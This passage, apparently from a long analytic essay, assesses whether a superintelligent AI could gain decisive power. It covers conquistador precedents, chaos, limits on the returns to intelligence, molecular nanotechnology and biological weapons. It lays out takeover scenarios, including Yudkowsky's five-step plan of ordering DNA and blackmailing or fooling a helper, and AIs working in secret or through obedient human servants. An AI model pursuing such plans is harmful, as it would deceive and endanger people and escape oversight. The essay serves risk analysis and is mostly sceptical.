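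Chapman's argument also leaves intelligence as part of the explanation. Stewart-Williams points out in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that the height of chimpanzee culture is still fishing for termites with twigs, as it was ten thousand years ago. Chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes did not learn to speak, let alone do science. Human culture is of little use to an animal that can't absorb it. Most plausibly, our ancestors became good enough at learning from each other for knowledge to accumulate, and that knowledge then gave humans most of their power.

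This makes the chimpanzee argument a weaker guide to how quickly intelligence brings power. Humans took an extremely long time to turn their brains' differences from chimpanzee brains into control of the planet, and most of the increase in their power came after their brains had stopped changing much. The argument also gives no indication of how much power the next increase in intelligence would bring.

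### What an AI would inherit

Proponents can answer that an AI wouldn't have to build up its own culture, because it would start with ours. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Raising and training a human expert takes twenty or thirty years, while an AI can copy itself in minutes. Grace thinks AI systems are probably better than people at extracting information from humanity's accumulated knowledge, and that this leaves them in a stronger position than the simple story about individual intelligence would suggest.

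This answers Chapman's objection about time, since the AI could start from what humanity already knows. It also makes the AI's power depend on what people have recorded. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined someone in 1950 with the code and computers to train a modern language model. The model might not have been able to do much, because there was no internet for it to learn from. Grace adds that people learn some things from habits, apprenticeships and objects such as factories, and that an AI may not find all of this in text.

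It is also unclear whether an AI could surpass people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees. People accumulate a great deal of knowledge across generations, while chimpanzees accumulate almost none. An AI might accumulate knowledge much faster than people, but people would still be adding to theirs. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues that chimpanzees can hardly understand human science or politics, while people have concepts from physics and computing that apply to any possible intelligence. This difference is real, but understanding an opponent in general terms doesn't provide a way to stop it.

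If power comes mostly from a whole society's work, as Grace's account of culture suggests, an AI somewhat smarter than any person is unlikely to match a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it. Grace expects a single somewhat superhuman AI to make a large contribution to one research project at most. The argument does not apply to a set of AIs that together did as much thinking as a million human civilisations, and she regards the quantity of AI labour as an open empirical question.

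### Intelligence against other advantages

Differences between people also offer some evidence, which suggests a fairly weak link between intelligence and power. Grace cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI may start without them.

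Proponents can object that humans are too similar for comparisons between them to reveal much about a superintelligence. Grace doubts this, because the gap between the best and worst human chess players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But chess is a single skill that some people practise for decades. The earnings figures measure the effect of a modest advantage in a society where everyone uses the same technology and obeys the same laws, so extending them to something far outside the human range is risky.

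Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to this step in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book. He thought Bostrom assumed that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power, enough for one machine to outwit eight billion people working together. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Bostrom's actual claims were weaker. Takeover doesn't require omnipotence, and eight billion people have never worked together on anything. Still, Davis was right that the size of the gain in power needs a separate argument.

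### Small forces that conquered empires

Small groups have sometimes defeated far larger ones. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo was arguing against what he later called, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a simplistic model of how military takeovers work.

| Conquest | European force | Opponent | Local help | Disease and civil war |
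|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first, with 13 horses and a few cannons | Aztec empire of several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the final assault | Smallpox during the war |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers at first | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Both under way when he arrived |
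| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Ports of much richer states, some with more cannons than he had | Allies from local conflicts | Neither played a part |

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of this kind of expedition and their opponents had none. They seemed to know which promises they could break and whom they could persuade to join them.

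Some readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. The order of events in Mexico supports a mixed explanation. Cortés took the emperor hostage in November 1519, before smallpox had reached the country, so disease can't explain that. But the Aztecs drove him out of their capital the following summer, inflicting heavy losses. He captured it in 1521, after smallpox had killed many of its people and another emperor. By then his army had between 80 and 200 local warriors for every Spaniard.

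An epidemic had probably killed Peru's previous emperor and so helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Afonso's victories are the best evidence that a small force can succeed without such luck, but he wanted to hold strategic ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. Even so, his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, and says that the conquistadors had few failures. Some of those failures were serious. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Florida had no empire whose ruler he could seize. Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor whom millions of people were used to obeying, and each governed through his captive for a time.

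In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the conquistadors to show that small advantages in technology and planning can bring dominance. The conquests support that claim, and they count against the view that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence, because the Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. Their advantages came from steel, ships, horses and experience. Like the Normans at Hastings, they also arrived with an army, though a small one. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might substitute for the experience that helped the Spanish, which is possible, but the conquests can't show it.

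He thinks the role of allies in the conquests suggests a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than the war of humans against robots that people tend to imagine. In this scenario, the group with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers.

### Can thought replace experiments?

An AI that wanted a technological lead like the conquistadors' would have to learn things that nobody yet knows. Some proponents think it could do so from very little data. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity receives a series of pictures from another universe, one every ten years, encoded in flickering stars. The people in the story, who are much cleverer than us, work out the other universe's physics from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering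 general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The argument depends on how much information a picture could contain in principle. One bit of data can at best halve the number of equally likely hypotheses, so 1,000 bits could single out one hypothesis among 2^1,000. A photograph contains millions of bits, and the basic laws of physics are short enough to write on a page. By these figures, people learn far less from what they see than is theoretically possible.

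The limit is so generous because it assumes that every bit is relevant to the question. titotal, the physicist who criticised the nanotechnology example, pointed out in a reply about the apple that two falling apples don't visibly move towards each other. To an observer who knows nothing of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton's law that masses attract. The attraction is real, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force, so more frames from the webcam wouldn't reveal it. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1798, but he used a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

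In the post, titotal shows a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and invites readers to look for general relativity in them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that doesn't include general relativity.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of the theory, so titotal's objections don't quite refute him. But an AI that wants to build something has to know which of its hypotheses is true. No real AI would be confined to three frames of video, though, as titotal accepts. It would have the results of centuries of experiments. Whether those results already contain the answers it needs will depend on the invention.

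Yudkowsky and Soares make a more moderate case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement. They concede that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car that goes ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

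They then argue that thinking can also reduce the time spent on experiments. An AI might notice that old data already answer a question, or find a quicker test. It could run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They point out that the Human Genome Project mapped most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years early because its scientists kept improving their methods.

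Einstein is another of their examples. Astronomers did not test general relativity on new data until 1919, more than three years after he completed it, but careful thinkers had good reason to accept it earlier because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. This is a good example of thought making a new experiment unnecessary, though the thought depended on measurements of Mercury's position that astronomers had spent generations making.

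The takeover at the end of *That Alien Message* relies more on speed than on clever deduction. The humans gain access to the aliens' network, read their physics papers, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that grow into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans are thinking about 60 billion times faster. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that digital minds could run about 10,000 times faster than ours on existing hardware. At that speed, an AI could do about 82 years of thinking in three days, which is a lot, but closer to one person's career than to the half a billion years in the story.

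### The limits of prediction

Some things are impossible to predict however much data and time an AI has. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts explain why in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten days a detailed simulation is less accurate than the historical average for the place and season.

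In the simpler case of pinball, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper (Heninger, 2023, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*). After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times (5^12), to the size of the bumpers. A player who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict only three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

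*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the argument would also rule out much of what people have learned to do, since the world was just as chaotic for our ancestors. Anyone who claims that chaos would stop a superintelligence would have to show that humanity has already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. People can also control some chaotic systems without predicting them. A double pendulum, which normally swings about wildly, will stand upright if its base vibrates fast enough. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay added that a capable AI would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

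These replies refute the idea that chaos makes takeover impossible, but chaos still rules out some kinds of plan. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an example that no intelligence could plan, in which an AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, setting off a chain of events that ends in deadly factories. For a plan to work, the AI would have to keep watching what happens and correcting course, much as someone controlling the weather would have to intervene every day. Each correction would give people another chance to notice what the AI is doing.

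The same page discusses an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and everyone falls back on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at running a company or a country. AI Impacts doubts this, because finding good rules of thumb also takes skill, and the Swedish figures may only mean that leaders need other qualities, such as charisma. It thinks the argument shows that a superintelligence's advantage would be smaller than many people expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

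### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a general way to think about these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field, and Amodei proposes asking how much a little more intelligence would help with everything else held fixed. He calls this benefit the *marginal returns to intelligence*. It can be small when something else is scarce, just as more pilots won't help an air force that has run out of planes.

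He lists five things that can limit those returns. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but depend on what accelerators can measure. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and their unwillingness to change. And the laws of physics set some limits, such as the speed of light.

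Only the laws of physics are completely fixed. Amodei expects the other limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them. AI could design laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments, build instruments that collect the missing data, or help reform clinical trials. But he expects little improvement in the limits set by chaos.

His forecast for biology suggests how much he thinks the limits matter. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel prizewinners, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He predicts that they would achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have done in 50 to 100. This would transform medicine, but progress would speed up only about tenfold, while the amount of thinking would increase far more than that.

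Amodei was writing about the benefits of AI and assumed that it would obey the law. A hostile AI could ignore some of the human limits, such as the requirement to prove that a product is safe. But people who discovered what it was doing would try to stop it.

The returns also depend on how much room for improvement a task leaves, which Grace calls headroom. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligent designer couldn't make a fork twice as good. Headroom is much greater in contests, where a side gains by being better than its opponent, and in work where thinking is the slow part. AI research may be an example of such work. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that AI could automate its own development without robots or laboratories, because researchers at the leading companies work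 entirely on computers. But their experiments need computing power, so this work has a bottleneck too.

### Theorems and drug trials in 2026

By late 2026, AI had produced striking results in fields where nearly all the work is thinking. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with their size, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many experts had expected a different answer. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof, so an AI can find its mistakes quickly and try again.

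Medicine has moved more slowly. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine announced that it had given rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is the large final test before a company applies for approval, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Insilico has said it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, which it chose in early 2021. If regulators approve the drug around 2030, the whole process will have taken more than ten years, and an AI that designed the same drug instantly would have shortened it by only about 18 months.

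This fits Amodei's account well. More intelligence brought rapid progress where intelligence was the scarce input, but much less where patients, time and regulators were scarce. The comparison is an imperfect test, though, because the systems that helped to find rentosertib were far weaker than the AI of late 2026. Trials also take longer when a drug's effect is small or hard to measure, so a better drug might get through faster. And trials are slow partly because societies insist on strong evidence before a medicine is sold to the public, so their length is little guide to how long it would take to make something harmful.

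The theorems are equally limited as evidence for the premise. They remove one reason to doubt it, that AI might never surpass the best human thinkers at anything deep. But they don't show that this ability brings power over people, and great mathematicians have rarely had much power.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on the human limits in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued earlier that a company can release software to everyone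 in the world overnight, but people need time to change their habits and working methods before they benefit from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes and disputes that passage.

Seizing power is an open-ended task that nobody can practise thousands of times against an automatic checker, so the chasm is some reason to expect AI to be worse at it than at mathematics. The argument about organisations is harder to apply to takeover. If an AI can gain power only when people put it in charge of things, slow adoption gives them time to notice problems and change their minds. But an AI already inside a company's computers doesn't have to wait for the company to reorganise, and an organisation that is slow to adopt new tools may be just as slow to detect an intruder and respond.

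## Could an AI invent a decisive weapon?

A powerful enough invention could make up for an AI's lack of robots, allies and weapons. The candidate that proponents and critics have argued about most is molecular nanotechnology, which the AI in Yudkowsky's story reaches by ordering custom DNA. He published the story in 2008, and Grace's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes it in five steps:

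1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to write DNA for proteins that do particular jobs.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and post the results.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a primitive machine that works in liquid and accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
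5. That machine builds better machines, which build better ones still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

As of late 2026, much of what the early steps require already exists, but the last two steps, which would give the AI its power, are still speculative.

### From protein folding to the beaker

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape it folds into. In 2008, nobody could reliably predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, did so for many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, whose laboratory designs proteins that don't exist in nature. Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence making this breakthrough,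 so it counts in his favour that a far weaker system made it.

But his AI must also design proteins that play chosen parts in "a complex chemical interaction", which is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. Biologists can now design a protein that sticks to a chosen target, though they usually make many candidates and keep the few that work. Nobody has designed a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a machine that can be programmed to build things.

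Ordering DNA was already routine when Yudkowsky wrote, and some suppliers advertised a 72-hour turnaround. Many suppliers now check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, an obstacle that doesn't appear in the story. Some companies also rent out laboratories where robots run experiments that customers specify online. These robots handle a limited range of standard procedures, and people still stock and repair the equipment. An AI would need a specialised automated laboratory to do original research without people doing the lab work. titotal, the physicist who examined the nanotechnology example, thinks building one would require people and probably take more than a few years.

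Whether the AI could hire or deceive a helper depends more on persuasion than invention. But the story makes the helper's job very simple by assuming that the AI's instructions are right and that anyone can follow them. If the first mixture did nothing, the helper would need to run tests so that the AI could find out why.

The primitive machine in the beaker has no real counterpart outside living cells. titotal lists the nearest achievements. Researchers have folded DNA into cubes and flasks, and one team used a DNA robot to target tumours in mice. A British team built a chemical arm that picks up a molecule and drops it in another position in response to changes in conditions such as the liquid's acidity. Each of these devices does one job, whereas Yudkowsky's machine has to take instructions and build whatever they describe. Ribosomes, which are parts of cells, do follow instructions, but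 they make only proteins.

### Building with single atoms

The idea of molecular nanotechnology comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Nanosystems* (1992) is its main technical defence. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to making LEGO models by shaking a bag of bricks, because molecules collide at random and some of them stick. In *mechanosynthesis*, a machine would instead hold a reactive fragment in an exact position and press it into place, like a person adding one brick at a time.

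Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began an informal effort to develop this in 2000, which grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration. They imagined a factory that might fit on a desk, take in simple gases such as propane and turn out complex machines. It would be made of the same kinds of parts it could make, so it could in principle build another factory. They planned to use *diamondoid* materials. Most chemists use the word for a family of cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but nanotechnology advocates also use it for other very strong, stiff solids. Stiffness matters because a floppy arm can't place an atom precisely.

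Such machines would be decisive because they would be both a weapon and an industry. Yudkowsky and Soares report Drexler's calculations that tiny factories running on sunlight and air could double their number every hour and join together to build things as large as power plants. An AI with these factories would no longer need people to maintain its computers. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of a few months might be enough for it to destroy all its competitors.

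These calculations estimate what physics permits but give little guidance on how to build anything. In 1998, for example, Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire-like pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre across. He calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real cell of the same volume, letting a person hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody knows how to make one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design might not work, and use it only to argue that living things are far from the physical limits.

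The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that mechanosynthesis could work even in principle. He argued that a machine's "fat fingers" would be too big to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that its "sticky fingers" wouldn't let go of the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that his tools would position reactive groups of atoms and wouldn't need a separate finger for each atom.

### titotal's investigation of "diamondoid bacteria"

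In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called the end product of his story "diamondoid bacteria", which would copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. titotal found no matches for the phrase on Google Scholar, and its earliest use online seemed to be a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. The nearest thing scientists had studied was mechanosynthesis with diamond, so titotal looked into how far Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues had got with it.

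They had planned four stages: make mechanosynthesis work, use it to build complex structures, run huge numbers of these operations in parallel, and then build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication they listed was theory or simulation.

One of the papers simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool has to bond to the carbon rather than grip it, then break that bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to gluing a brick to one's hand, gluing the brick to a wall and ripping the hand away. The carbon bonded easily to the diamond, but when the tool pulled back, tearing the carbon off the diamond took less energy than releasing it. A germanium-tipped tool failed to deposit the carbon in four out of five runs, and a silicon-tipped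 one failed every time.

A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal found this surprising but did not know enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force to judge it. The original paper had also found that two tools could fuse at the tips, or that one could pull hydrogen atoms off another and become useless. Either would be a serious problem for a factory with millions of tools working side by side.

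Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic of Drexler's ideas, led the project's only experimental team. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface. Without clear images, researchers can't tell whether they have added atoms to a surface. The microscope works by bringing a very fine tip close to the sample, and the tip often gets damaged. With silicon, the team could repair the tip by pushing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, where they flipped a tiny mechanical switch but did not deposit atoms.

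titotal concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty added that nobody had yet used this kind of microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The field's own forecasts had been much too hopeful. Drexler's rough estimate in 1995 was that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would come by 2010.

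### Carbon on silicon in 2026

titotal described this line of research in 2023 as "fairly dead", but a company in Ottawa, CBN Nano Technologies, has since published experiments that achieve part of what the simulations were about. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors. In the main experiment, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon.

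The instrument is an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and uses a small electric current to detect the atoms below. In the CBN version, the moving part is a flat-ended silicon chip, and tall molecules standing on the surface beneath it act as the needles. Each molecule is also a tool, with three legs, a stiff cage containing a germanium atom, and a pair of carbon atoms at the top covered by a protective iodine atom.

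To place the carbon, the team first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which left two reactive spots. They knocked the iodine off a tool, lined the tool up with the spots and switched off the voltage, so that only mechanical force would drive the reaction. Then they brought the chip and the tool together repeatedly, going 50 trillionths of a metre further each time and taking an image after each attempt. When the carbon touched the chip, it bonded with the silicon. As the chip pulled away, the bond between the carbon and the germanium usually broke, leaving the carbon on the chip.

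This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Cowie and colleagues also arranged nine carbon pairs in an X, and stacked pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplying these gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without an error.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which their calculations suggested would hold on more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

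Given these results, titotal's 2023 statement that depositing a single pair of carbon atoms "turned out to be too hard" is no longer true, at least on silicon. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the fat and sticky fingers are design problems in these systems, not laws of nature. Biostasis has a stake in the matter because it is a newsletter about cryonics, whose supporters hope that such machines will one day repair frozen bodies. Its narrow claim still seems right, and it acknowledges that nobody has built an assembler.

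Nobody has yet made a working machine part this way, let alone a machine that copies itself. The longest carbon chain built so far has four atoms, while one of Drexler's gear designs has about 3,500. If each operation added two atoms, the gear would take about 1,750 operations. For an even chance of finishing it without a mistake, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 2,500, compared with one in 15 for the first carbon transfer. Correcting mistakes along the way would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues removed some stray silicon atoms left by an earlier step. But the operations happen one at a time in a vacuum, at −269°C for the carbon work, and each transfer uses up a tool.

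The experiments are also a small test of how far theory can replace laboratory work. When the tool pulls away, either of two bonds could break, and Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts. If anything, this tiny difference suggested that the carbon would usually come back off the chip, but in experiments it usually stayed on. The calculation about replacing germanium with carbon was right, because the difference it predicted was larger. A superintelligence would calculate better, but it would probably still meet close cases that only a test could settle.

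### Does the example still work as a lower bound?

Yudkowsky offered the scenario only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but it isn't one if an AI couldn't build the nanomachines in a useful amount of time.

The reply works better as a claim about what is physically possible, and the two sides hardly disagree about that. In a comment on titotal's post, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a roughly 95% chance that some general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory is possible, if it can use any material. titotal gave a chance above 95% that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but didn't know how much more impressive.

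Showing that a technology is physically possible does little to establish when it could be built. Yudkowsky and Soares praise the physicist Richard Feynman for calculating in 1959 that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this with a modern memory card, whose storage element is larger than Feynman's speck and holds about one fifty-seventh as much. Feynman was right about the direction of technology, but engineers have not reached his figure after more than sixty years of well-funded work. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI could do the same engineering much faster, but that is a separate claim from physical possibility.

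They now say that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book, whose takeover scenario doesn't use atom-by-atom manufacturing. This is a fair defence of the book, but only some of titotal's obstacles, such as the trouble with microscope tips, are specific to diamond. Slow experiments would affect almost any new invention.

### Engineered biology instead of diamond

In the comments on titotal's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" drew attention to the lack of known ways to build with diamond. (Covalent bonds are the strong kind that hold diamond together.) He and Soares now put more weight on biology. Algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes follow instructions to make proteins, some of which produce other materials,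 including bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could use such proteins to make smaller and more precise tools.

Algae prove that self-copying machines are possible, which answers any objection that the whole idea is absurd, but they don't show that an AI could make something much more powerful than algae. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution is a poor designer because every small change has to be useful by itself. Freely rotating wheels, for example, seem to have evolved only three times. An intelligent designer could make several changes at once, so evolution has probably missed some useful designs.

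The difficulty is that the argument's two halves rely on different materials. Proteins are easy to make because cells already make them, but nanomachines' promised superiority over living things comes mainly from stiff, strong parts. Muireall pointed out in a comment on titotal's post that, without stiff parts, a nanomachine starts to work much as a cell does. Its materials drift, each step succeeds only some of the time, and it needs other machinery for repairs and recycling.

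Even the advantage in strength depends on the kind of strength. In a reply titled *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the blogger bhauth notes that a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of proteins.

An AI would therefore need a way to get from soft machines to stiff ones, which is the last step of Yudkowsky's story. titotal doubts that biology helps much with this step. A biological robot wouldn't stop two reactive tools from sticking together, and because it wobbles in warm liquid, it seems worse at holding them than a computer-controlled microscope. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "almost certainly possible" for proteins to form tiny arms that move individual atoms, but they don't describe one. Until someone does, using biology makes the early steps easier but leaves the last one about as hard as before.

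### What if progress speeds up?

The forecast of 60 years assumed that research would continue at its current rate. In the main discussion of AI, titotal considered only the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Proponents expect such an explosion, so the forecast does not cover the scenario they have in mind.

The rate of research has also been very low. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' contributions of time and equipment at about $200,000 a year up to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. CBN's paper on carbon has 47 authors and had funding from the Canadian government. If a few dozen people could make this much progress, a much larger effort could presumably make more. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what it would mean for AI to compress a century of progress into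 a decade. At that rate, 60 years of research would take six.

Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance that a million superintelligences could build "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" in a few years. He put the chance that it would consist of diamondoid at only 5%, which is within titotal's range of 0 to 10% for whether a diamondoid factory is possible at all. He called the 50% a wild guess and suspected that titotal's numbers were too.

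titotal disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about laboratories. titotal argues that an AI working in secret would either have to rely on human staff, whose research would go at a human pace, or first spend years building an automated laboratory. Simulation wouldn't remove the problem, since the equations of quantum chemistry are too hard to solve exactly, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect careful thought to eliminate most of the delay. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare software, which engineers fix as they go, with space probes, which engineers perfect before launch because mistakes are so expensive. A fast-thinking AI might plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. But space probe designers rely on thoroughly tested physics, and much of the physics of a nanofactory would be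 new.

Kokotajlo responded to the dilemma by suggesting that the AIs might not be working in secret. He thought a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" could build an automated laboratory within a year or two. titotal replied that someone in that nation would probably warn the rest of the world.

This answers the 60-year forecast quite well, but it also changes the role of the invention. In Yudkowsky's original story, a program with only an internet connection gains physical power through nanotechnology. In Kokotajlo's version, the AIs can already use a country's laboratories and workers, and nanotechnology adds to their power. An intelligence explosion makes a decisive invention considerably more likely, but mainly for AIs that people have already put in a powerful position. An AI that had to hide would still need to run experiments, which are slow and visible.

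### Biological weapons

An AI might not need to invent a new kind of machine, since diseases already copy themselves and spread. AI companies take this part of the argument most seriously as a near-term danger, although they worry more about people misusing AI than about an AI acting on its own.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

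So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against the idea that the models of 2025 could turn almost anyone into a competent biologist, but much weaker evidence that they were no help.

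The helper in Yudkowsky's story might not be able to do the laboratory work. Such work takes practice, and someone who has never done it will often fail even with an expert adviser. An AI could employ professionals instead, who would be more likely to do the work properly but also more likely to ask what it was for.

The trial provides very little evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The models that Hong and colleagues tested were far weaker than those of late 2026, which are not superintelligent either. The tasks were also ones that biologists already knew how to do, so participants without AI could look up much of what they needed. A superintelligence's advantage would be greatest in inventing unknown technologies, where there is nothing to look up. The trial also measured how much AI helps people who mainly lack practical skill. A superintelligence with a staff of experienced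 scientists would have a different limitation, probably the time its experiments took.

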